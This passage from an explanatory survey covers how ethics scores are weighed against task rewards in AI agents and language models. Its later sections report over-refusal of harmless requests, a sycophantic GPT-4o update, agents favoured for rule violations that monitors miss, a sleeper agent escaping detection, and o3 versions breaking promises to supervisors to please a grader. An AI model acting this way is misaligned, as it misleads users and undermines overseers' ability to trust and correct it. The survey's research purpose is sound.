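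Multiplying the scores instead of adding them is less strict than it looks, because it rules out an option only if one of the scores is exactly zero, which is rare with a trained scorer. Otherwise, doubling an option's task value makes up for halving its acceptability. If killing the owner had a task value above 90, it would score higher than asking, even with an acceptability of 0.05. Multiplying does have the advantage that the ranking stays the same if every task value becomes ten times larger, whereas the ranking can change when scores are added.

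If the agent uses the minimum of the two scores, a high score can't make up for a low one. But this rule compares the scores directly, so the result depends on their scales. If the designer divided the task values by 80 to fit them between 0 and 1, asking would have a task score of only 0.06. That would be its minimum, against 0.3 for stealing, so the agent would steal.

Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, compares options on ethics first and uses task value only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a planner that gives up a large reward for a safer route, and takes the larger reward only where the routes are equally safe. Even a tiny gain in safety therefore outweighs any reward. That works if safety is an exact quantity, but a learned scorer rarely gives two options the same estimate. The 0.08 difference between the estimates for asking and waiting then decides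 the choice, causing the same paralysis as the very large weight did earlier.

*Scalar reward is not enough* points out that no single number can represent strict priority in general. When the scores can take only a limited set of values, a large enough weight on acceptability can reproduce it. If acceptability has two decimal places and task values run from 0 to 80, any weight above 8,000 gives the same ranking as strict priority, and so leads to the same paralysis.

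A gate on ethics has the same strengths and weakness as the thresholds and filters described earlier. It avoids the paralysis and never accepts an unacceptable act in exchange for points, but the disguised theft, with an acceptability of 0.8, passes the gate and scores 81. An agent that used the minimum would still choose to ask here, because the theft's 0.8 is lower than the 0.9 for asking.

The order of the scores also matters. If a designer made task success the primary reward and ethics the secondary one, every failed attempt would score 0. An agent caught stealing the key would score the same as one that asked politely and was refused, so an agent would have no reason to avoid harm in any attempt it expected to fail.

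## Putting rival moral views on one scale

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how wrong an act is, because they hold different moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, may lie to save a life, while a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, may refuse to. A designer who is unsure which theory is right has to combine them into one ethics score before weighing it against the task.

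### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat the problem much like a bet. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for an act, and "credence" for a person's degree of belief in the theory. The person multiplies each theory's value for an act by their credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the act with the highest total:

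expected choiceworthiness of a = C₁ · V₁(a) + C₂ · V₂(a) + …

where C₁ is the credence in theory 1 and V₁(a) is the value that theory gives to act a.

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) applies the rule to someone who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. This person has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, which condemns the lie, and two thirds in utilitarianism, which slightly favours it. The last two columns below repeat the calculation with every Kantian value divided by 100.

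| Act | Kantian value | Utilitarian value | Expected | Kantian value ÷ 100 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 | −1 | 1.0 |

With the original numbers, the person should tell the truth because much more is at stake if Kantian ethics is true. This holds even though they think lying is probably right.

One simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that which act the rule favours depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose someone who could kill one person to save ten has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a theory that forbids the killing. Under the rule, this person should kill. If the person then learns that utilitarianism comes in two versions and gives each 30 percent, the person should not kill, although both versions still recommend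 killing.

Another rule is to choose the act most likely to be right. In one of their cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, but this rule never selects it because Susan is certain that it is wrong. Expected choiceworthiness selects it if the extreme wrongs are bad enough.

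### When the units decide

In the table, dividing the Kantian values by 100 reverses the choice, as would dividing them by any number above 55. Within Kantian ethics, telling the truth is still the preferred option, and the ratios between differences in value are the same. A theory of this kind has no natural unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

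MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can often compare theories. Suppose someone who gives extra weight to relatives comes to believe that everyone counts equally. They could raise strangers to the weight they gave relatives or lower relatives to the weight they gave strangers, and their reason for changing their mind suggests which. If they decided that family ties are arbitrary, raising strangers makes more sense. On this account, choiceworthiness has a scale that doesn't depend on any one theory, and a theory with all its values multiplied by 100 is a different theory. The person then divides their credence among these differently scaled versions.

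This is plausible for closely related theories, but it doesn't help a designer much with utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Someone who has no idea whether the Kantian values should be 100 times larger also has no idea how to divide their credence between the two versions.

### High stakes at low credence

If a theory claims that enough is at stake, it can decide the choice even when hardly anyone believes it. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug has a credence of 99 percent in utilitarianism, which gives lying a value of 9.99 and not lying 0. The other 1 percent goes to a theory that forbids all lies. If that theory gives lying a value of −1,000, the total for lying is

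0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.11

and Doug should let ten people die. If Doug's credence in the second theory were only 1 in 10,000, a value of about −100,000 would have the same effect. An infinite penalty outweighs everything at any credence above zero. If Doug also gives some credence to a theory on which failing to save lives is infinitely wrong, both options have a total of minus infinity and the rule can't compare them.

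MacAskill and colleagues answer that the same problem arises in ordinary decisions under risk, such as whether to accept a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts this because a person can perhaps limit how much they care about prizes, but can't put a limit on a moral theory that counts every additional life as much as the last. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) goes further and argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, the quantity in the formula is undefined.

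A different remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values. This removes the arbitrary units and stops extreme theories from dominating. Baker objects that it also makes the rule insensitive to real differences in the stakes.

### Two ways for theories to vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) turns these ideas into training methods and tests them on trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In the basic version, an agent moving around a small grid can step on a switch that diverts the trolley from X people to one bystander, with X between 1 and 10. Under utilitarianism, doing nothing scores −X and diverting scores −1. Under deontology, which here counts only harm that the agent causes, doing nothing scores 0 and diverting scores −1.

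They first confirmed that the agent's choice depends on the units used for each moral theory. At X = 5 and equal credences, expected choiceworthiness is −1 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts. If every deontological value is multiplied by ten, diverting falls to −5.5 and the agent does nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units, so they used voting. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program gets the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and learns to spend it in the way that best serves its theory. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

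In variance voting, the programs have no such freedom, because the votes come directly from each theory's Q-values:

chosen action = argmax over a of Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of theory i's Q-values over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how far its Q-values typically are from that average in the situations the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's values by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the theory's vote stays the same.

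No voting method has every property one would want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting rule must be a dictatorship if it meets two conditions. The Pareto condition forbids choosing an action when every theory prefers another. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option can't make the rule switch between two existing options. Variance voting meets the Pareto condition but not independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets independence but not the Pareto condition, though they have no proof.

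An agent could also pick a theory at random, in proportion to its credence in each. But if it had a credence of 0.1 percent in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever, it would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 choices.

### How the trained agents behaved

In the basic trolley problem, the number of people at risk did not affect the Nash agent's choice. Each theory's voting program used all its votes on its preferred action, even if the other action was nearly as good under that theory, so the theory with more credence prevailed. The number of people had some effect when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because the programs could then benefit from saving votes for a more serious case.

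The variance agent took account of X every time. If the problem is treated as a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10, the formula gives a σ of about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With equal credences, the agent then diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. This partly answers Baker's objection, because the agent responds when one situation is more serious than another. However, it still ignores the difference when every situation is more serious under one theory than under its rivals.

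Another environment offered a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing, deontology favoured doing nothing, and diverting was tolerable to both. Apart from minor glitches, the Nash agent never diverted the trolley, while the variance agent did so when the credences were similar. (Variance voting is still a weighted sum, so it would miss a compromise that lies in a dent in the Pareto front.)

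The variance agent did badly when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory ever favoured it, but its presence often changed the agent's choice from diverting to doing nothing. In the single-choice calculation, the extra option raises σ to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. This reduces the weight of utilitarianism's preference for diverting so much that, at equal credences, the agent diverts only if X exceeds 32. Nash voting was unaffected. Designers could delete options that every theory rejects, but this fails if even one theory with a tiny credence favours doomsday.

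In a further test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Under ordinary Q-learning, it often told the lie and then left the man alone, which is not the best choice under either theory. Q-learning calculated utilitarianism's Q-value for lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next move, but deontology then outvoted it. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the problem by updating each Q-value from the action that the agent actually takes next.

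The researchers wrote the moral values by hand, used tiny environments and ran each version once. Nash voting was often unstable in training. The experiments are good evidence of how the voting rules work, but they don't show which rule is morally better.

### Ranking norms

A designer can also rank moral norms without saying how much more one matters than another. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 trolley-style environments for testing agents against such rankings. Each norm gets a score M from 0 to 1 for how well the agent follows it, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each norm above it has the weight

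w = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in M that counts, usually 0.01. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1. With six, the top norm weighs about 20.8 billion times as much as the bottom one.

In one environment, doing nothing lets five people die, pulling a lever kills two, and pushing a bystander kills one. One norm is to avoid harming anyone by a personal act, such as a push, and the other is to minimise deaths.

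| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 2 | 0.998 | 0.602 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order changes the best action from the lever to the push. The scores also need careful reading, because in the third column an agent that lets five people die gets 0.995, almost the same as one that saves three of them.

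Rosen and colleagues trained four agents and compared them with random play. One learned from the task reward alone, and another from the task reward minus a weighted penalty for breaking norms. The other two, the Lagrangian and constrained agents, used standard safety methods, which maximise reward while trying to keep moral costs under a limit. The table gives average scores for four of the 14 combinations of scenario and ranking.

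| Scenario and top norm | Task only | Penalty | Lagrangian | Constrained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic switch, fewest humans harmed | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.265 |
| Seven-way switch, fewest humans harmed | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.053 |
| Push or switch, no personal harm | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.475 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

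The penalty agent scored highest in all 14. Random play beat the task-only agent in 12 and the Lagrangian agent in 13, so adding a safety method doesn't guarantee good conduct. Random play scored 0.956 in the last row, probably because an agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone.

The penalty agent had accurate moral information, as did the agents with a perfect scorer in the Jiminy Cricket games. Its penalties came from the same ranked norms that Rosen and colleagues used to grade it, and the environment reported every violation correctly.

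Ranking also requires strong moral assumptions. One of the rankings puts harm to humans above harm to animals, so saving one human in five outweighs sparing all the animals in the scenario. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force. Someone has to choose the order, and Tennant and colleagues point out that members of the same society may prefer different orders.

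### Numbers from scientific models

Some of the numbers in an ethics score could come from science. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, note that researchers have set the collision penalty in self-driving car experiments anywhere from −10 to −1,000. They replaced such hand-picked rewards with established models from the agent's field, and tested this on simulated drones in 20-by-20 grids.

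One drone carries a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. Its reward depends on the expected survival rate after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 · t^(−0.584)

Survival falls from 55 to 37 percent between the first minute and the second, but by less than 1 percentage point between the ninth and tenth. A fixed penalty per minute would treat both delays as equally bad. A second drone crosses a game reserve, and a predator-prey model estimates how much it disturbs the ecosystem. A third delivers disaster aid, with rewards based on predicted deaths, people affected and financial damage.

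Rigley and colleagues compared each model-based reward with five hand-set ones on five grids. The model-based wildlife drone disturbed no animals on any grid, while the hand-set versions often did. In the medical task, the model-based reward only matched the best hand-set one. In the disaster task, the model-based agent relieved more total damage than the hand-set average on four grids, although the best hand-set version sometimes did better. The hand-set results varied a lot with the numbers chosen. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the models because the measures of success were closely related to the quantities the models rewarded.

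A designer can use a model of survival to estimate how much harm a delay does, but not how much that harm matters compared with a broken promise. The disaster reward multiplies deaths, people affected and financial damage because Rigley and colleagues assumed that the three were equally important. This moral judgement can draw aid towards richer places, because predicted financial damage rises with an area's GDP. Rigley and colleagues agree that their method doesn't replace moral philosophy.

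### Is one reward enough?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether agents should learn from a single number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods that use several rewards as solutions to special cases.

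*Scalar reward is not enough* replies that agents need several separate rewards, to account for intelligence and to keep advanced systems in line with human values. Besides the objections to weighted sums discussed earlier, the disagreement is about when to settle the trade-offs. Once someone has decided how to trade honesty against welfare, a single reward can usually express that decision. Keeping the rewards separate lets people see what the agent is giving up and change the decision later. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents across many credences so that a designer could revise the credences without retraining. But as they point out, somebody still has to provide a rule for choosing among the efficient trade-offs.

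### Values that resist comparison

Some philosophers think that certain values have no exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could become an excellent clarinettist or an excellent philosopher. It may be that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small pay rise for the clarinettist would make music the better choice. But many people would find the choice just as hard after the pay rise.

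Giving each career a single number can't represent such a judgement. If neither number is higher, the two are equal. The pay rise must then give the clarinettist's career a higher number than the philosopher's, which contradicts the judgement that, even with the rise, it isn't better.

Some philosophers call the careers incommensurable or incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Whichever view is right, an agent with a single score will either rank the careers or treat them as exactly equal.

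MacAskill and colleagues suggest handling mild cases of incomparability by filling the gaps in a theory with numbers, in every way consistent with the comparisons it does make. Their method ranks one act above another only if it comes out ahead every time. For example, one theory, with a credence of 50 percent, might put act A ahead of act B by 6 points. A second theory, with the other 50 percent, can't rank them, but its other judgements imply that the gap is no more than 3 points either way. Act A is then ahead by at least 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If the second theory puts no limit on the gap, the method can't rank the two acts, however small one's credence in that theory. Such radical incomparability could therefore leave almost every choice unsettled.

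### The consistent chooser

Defenders of a single score can reply that any consistent chooser already behaves as if it were maximising one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

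People who say they never trade one value against another face a serious objection. If their choices under risk satisfy the axioms, those choices imply exchange rates between their values, even if they have never thought in numbers.

The theorem assumes completeness, which believers in incomparable values deny, so it can't be used to prove them wrong. Giving one value strict priority over another also violates the continuity axiom, which rules out values so important that no chance of losing them is small enough to accept. The theorem also leaves the unit of each utility function open, so it doesn't determine how to compare Kantian values with utilitarian ones.

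Without the axioms, one can still construct a function for any behaviour by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This works even for the variance agent, which changed its mind when doomsday became available, so such a function gives no guidance on how to act. Even when an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, its utility function only describes those preferences, and a thief's preferences can satisfy them too. A designer has to write the ethics score before the agent acts, and can use the theorem to derive the exchange rates only if someone already has complete and consistent preferences.

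## Language models trained on moral and safety scores

The agents in the text games consulted their scores each time they acted. With a language model, the scoring usually happens only in training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When someone later asks it a question, the model simply produces words, and nothing has to compare options or consult an ethics scorer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes the same point about training on human preferences: "in deployment the reward is gone", and what remains is learned behaviour. (A developer can still have a grader pick among several answers at the moment of use, as in best-of-n sampling, but that takes extra computation for every question.)

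A developer therefore can't increase the weight on ethics afterwards, as Mujtaba and colleagues did with their game agents, without further training. A grader's mistake also does more damage, because training can teach the model to repeat it in situations that no grader scored.

High scores also don't establish what the model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that a model can reliably earn high reward without an internal concept of reward. A model with good ethics scores may have learned to behave well, to talk in a way that graders rate highly, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce it.

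### Rewarding good moral arguments

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better about moral dilemmas also learns to judge them better (*Consistency Is Not Validity*). They took their dilemmas from four classic novels. A large model found the conflicts and wrote each one in formal logic, as a situation and two duties. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers posed each of the 156 from the viewpoint of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts.

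They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and then acted as its own judge, comparing all 28 pairs of answers on the quality of the argument. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a pair counted as a tie if the swap changed its preference. The researchers converted the wins and ties into a strength s for each answer, using

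P(answer i beats answer j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν · e^(sⱼ))

where ν (nu) is a number above 1 that leaves room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40 percent of the time and tie in the other 20 percent. An answer's reward was its strength, minus a penalty if it was longer than the group's average. Training made the answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the other seven. Neither people nor a list of correct verdicts supplied any part of the reward.

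The judge was reasonably accurate. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first about two-thirds of the time. In those cases, it picked the argument that people preferred 78.5 percent of the time. The figure was 93 percent where people had a strong preference and 55 percent where they had almost none.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three outside benchmarks:

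- MoralChoice has 680 ambiguous scenarios. They measured how often the model's verdict flipped when the two options appeared in the opposite order.
- ELEPHANT has 1,391 posts from people seeking advice. They measured how often the model hedged, how often it accepted the user's framing of the problem, and how often it sided with the narrator whichever party to a conflict was telling the story, which is called moral sycophancy.
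- MORABLES has 709 fables. The model had to pick the right moral from five options.

The last column below shows what happened when they left the model untrained and put four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
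| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved the verdict flips and removed most of the hedging, so the model appeared much more certain of its moral views. But it sided with the narrator almost as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and did slightly worse on the fables, the only test with clearly right answers. A developer who had measured only flips would have concluded that the model's moral judgement had improved, even though a model can avoid flips by giving the same wrong verdict every time.

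The main change was in how the model wrote. "Must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation between its first and second passes through the dilemmas. Much of that came from longer answers, and the rise was about a quarter of a standard deviation after adjusting for length. Words such as "because" and "though" became rarer, and "thus" became more common. The model's own judging drove the change in style, since "must" and "should" were more strongly associated with reward than any other feature of style the researchers tracked. The style spread under all five theories, and Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in the Kantian answers, so the model had picked up the tone of a moral verdict without adopting a particular doctrine.

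De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will do so in the easiest way, by accepting whatever premises the user supplies. The reward did not depend on whether those premises were fair. The untrained model with four examples fits this explanation, because it was the most decisive version and accepted the user's framing nearly four times as often as the trained one. The examples reduced sycophancy only because the researchers had picked them for that purpose. With examples chosen at random, sycophancy was 48.8 percent.

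The trained model also became more consistent only on the task it was rewarded for. When it compared other people's arguments, it changed its preference in 38.5 percent of pairs after a swap, up from 29.9 percent.

The study used one small model and trained each version once. In two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, training again improved consistency but not judgement, and both variants were more sycophantic than the main version. Nobody rated the trained model's arguments by hand. The published results compare the model only before and after training, so they can't be used to tell whether its judgement first improved and then declined, as in the over-optimisation curves. They are good evidence that training can improve consistency without improving judgement, but weak evidence about what would happen with a larger model or with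 a judge that also checked the user's premises.

### An ethics term that the model scores itself

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, reports a better result from a model that assesses its own ethics. The background is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, known as emergent misalignment. If developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour in code, it can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář recreated this by training Qwen3-4B to hack code, and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading by adding a second term to the training loss:

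loss = task loss + λ · ethics loss

with λ set to 0.1.

To compute the ethics loss, the method asks a frozen copy of the model whether each answer and the reasoning behind it are ethical. If not, the model writes an ethical alternative, and the two answers form a training pair. Write y⁺ for the ethical answer, y⁻ for the unethical one, π for the model in training and π₀ for the frozen copy. The loss for the pair is

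−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the ethical answer becomes more likely, compared with the frozen copy, and the unethical one less likely. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Kolář asked the trained models 24 harmless questions and had a larger model, Qwen3-30B, rate the answers for alignment. The average over five runs was 91 with the ethics term and 85 without it. Other published methods scored between 86 and 90. The method that scored 90 had a reported spread of 0.8, so the ethics term's lead over it is small enough to be due to chance.

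The improvement over having no ethics term is more convincing, but hard to interpret. Kolář found no misconduct by human standards in many of the answers that the rating model had marked down. The model gave 85 or 90 to answers that merely differed from its own position. An average of 85 could therefore mean a few terrible answers among many good ones, or many answers marked down only for such differences.

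The ethics term barely affected how well the model learned to hack code. Kolář presents this as evidence that the method reduces performance only slightly. That would be an advantage on a harmless task, but here the task was itself misconduct. The term kept the misconduct from spreading to other conversations but did not stop the model from learning the behaviour that the task loss rewarded, as one would expect from a weight of 0.1.

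Kolář got similar scores with four versions of the ethical question: Asimov's three laws of robotics, the same laws with a later addition, what Jesus would do, and what a reasonable law-abiding person would do. Apparently the model already had a workable representation of bad conduct, which any of these questions could elicit.

That dependence on the original model is also the method's weak point. Kolář argues that if the starting model is ethical, each improved version will be too. But the method failed on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The self-assessment found nothing wrong while the bad behaviour was dormant, and worked only after the trigger had set it off.

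The two studies are compatible. Kolář used self-assessment to keep a model roughly as good as it had been, with a frozen copy as the standard. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped self-assessment would improve a model, but their model had no outside source from which to learn what better judgement was.

### Combining helpfulness with safety

Chat assistants face a version of the choice between stealing, asking and waiting. Given a risky request, a model can comply, help in part, or refuse. If training penalises harmful answers heavily and rewards help only slightly, refusing becomes the safer choice, and the model starts to refuse harmless requests too, which developers call over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues showed this in 2023 with XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused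 more than a third of them.

Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the fixed weight on safety with a limit on average harm. Training then maximises

average helpfulness − λ · (average harm − limit)

and adjusts λ as it goes. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls once harm is below it. The developer has to decide how much harm is tolerable, which is easier to discuss than an exchange rate between harm and help.

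Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that λ still sets how much reward makes up for a given amount of harm, and that the limit on harm applies only on average. A model can meet a limit of 0.01 even if one answer in a hundred has a harm of 1, as long as the other ninety-nine have none.

OpenAI took a different route for GPT-5, which it described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Its earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for questions in biology or computer security that a student and an attacker might ask in the same words. The new training scores the answer itself, with a reward of

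helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. OpenAI reports that the method made its models both safer and more helpful, and that the failures that remained were less severe.

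Like the gated rewards described earlier, the product gives no reward to a helpful answer whose safety score is zero. But only a score of exactly zero rules an answer out. If the safety grader mistakenly gives the full answer 0.7, that answer's reward is 0.7, which is higher than the general answer's.

Adding a new reward can also weaken the ones already in place. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI judged that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward, which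 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This can happen without anyone lowering a weight. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but when the two rewards are added with equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3.

The update passed OpenAI's usual checks, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so it relied on the favourable numbers. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

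### When breaking a rule pays

Developers also train models as agents that carry out long tasks. The agent earns a reward for completing the task and a penalty if a monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when such training favours a violation. In the simplest case, it does so if

extra task reward from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

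Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for breaking the rule and 4 for keeping it, and the penalty for being caught is 20. If the agent keeps its task reward when caught, breaking the rule gives a higher expected reward when the extra 6 exceeds 20 times the probability of detection, so when that probability is below 30 percent. If the agent loses its task reward too, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

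False alarms make the penalty less effective. If the monitor also flags 5 percent of the runs in which the agent kept the rule, honest work earns an average of 4 − 1 = 3, and violations earn a higher average score whenever the detection rate is below 35 percent. The deterrent depends on the difference between the rate at which the monitor flags violations and the rate at which it flags honest runs. A monitor built on classifiers like those for the MACHIAVELLI games, which raised far more false alarms than correct ones, would also penalise a good deal of honest work.

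*TAP* (2026) explains why a larger penalty may do little to fix this under GRPO, even if it exceeds the 60 required at a detection rate of, say, 10 percent. Standardising the rewards within each group cancels most of the increase, just as it cancelled the smaller weight on brevity earlier, so a violation in one attempt out of eight counts about the same whether the penalty is 20 or 2,000. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect, and training still rewards the agent for acting without checking first.

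*TAP* tested this by making the negative rewards four or eight times larger. In the risky environments, most runs still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before it acted. Where violations became less common, the agent did not check more often than before.

Better monitoring helps more directly, because it raises the probability of detection. Baum accepts this but argues that it leads to a contest with the agent in which even one loss for the developers may be unacceptable. Further training can make the agent better at both its task and avoiding detection, so the probability of detection may fall again. Baum thinks that with a sound method, more training would make the agent safer. Separate training in good conduct may not be enough either, if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary tasks and learns to follow the rules only during that training.

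Baum and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue more broadly that a penalty turns a rule into a trade-off, like a speeding fine that a driver in a hurry is willing to pay. A large enough gain outweighs any penalty, even if detection is certain, just as a big enough prize made the agent steal the key. The penalty also applies only when somebody notices the violation, so training can't favour an agent that always keeps the rule over one that keeps it only when it would be caught.

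This argument is about what the reward favours, and a model may not learn exactly that. A model penalised for many violations that the monitor noticed may avoid similar acts everywhere, much as people who learned as children not to steal mostly don't steal when nobody is looking. Baum and colleagues accept that something like this could happen, but reply that developers can't confirm it from training records, which contain no information about violations that nobody noticed. That is a good reason not to rely on penalties alone where a single violation would be very serious, but it doesn't show that such violations are common.

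### Models that follow the grader

An agent could also respond to these incentives more directly, by forming beliefs about what its grader rewards and acting on them. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests is hacking its reward even if it doesn't know that a grader exists. A reward-seeker, however, may behave well if it believes that its grader rewards good behaviour.

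For that reason, ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims will act alike. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. In one set, the grader rewarded one way of writing a loop in Python and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. OpenAI's companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the result as

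grader gap = rate of a feature if the grader prefers it − rate of the feature if the grader prefers its opposite

A model that ignores its grader and follows users would have a negative gap, because in each case the users want the opposite of what the grader rewards.

One test was about honesty. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The models were an early and a late version from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3.

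| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so the documents didn't cause it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. In this test, its honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward.

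The same trend appeared in coding style. Across 14 evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow over the training run, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less. The method also gave the expected results on models whose habits the researchers knew. In an open model that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version.

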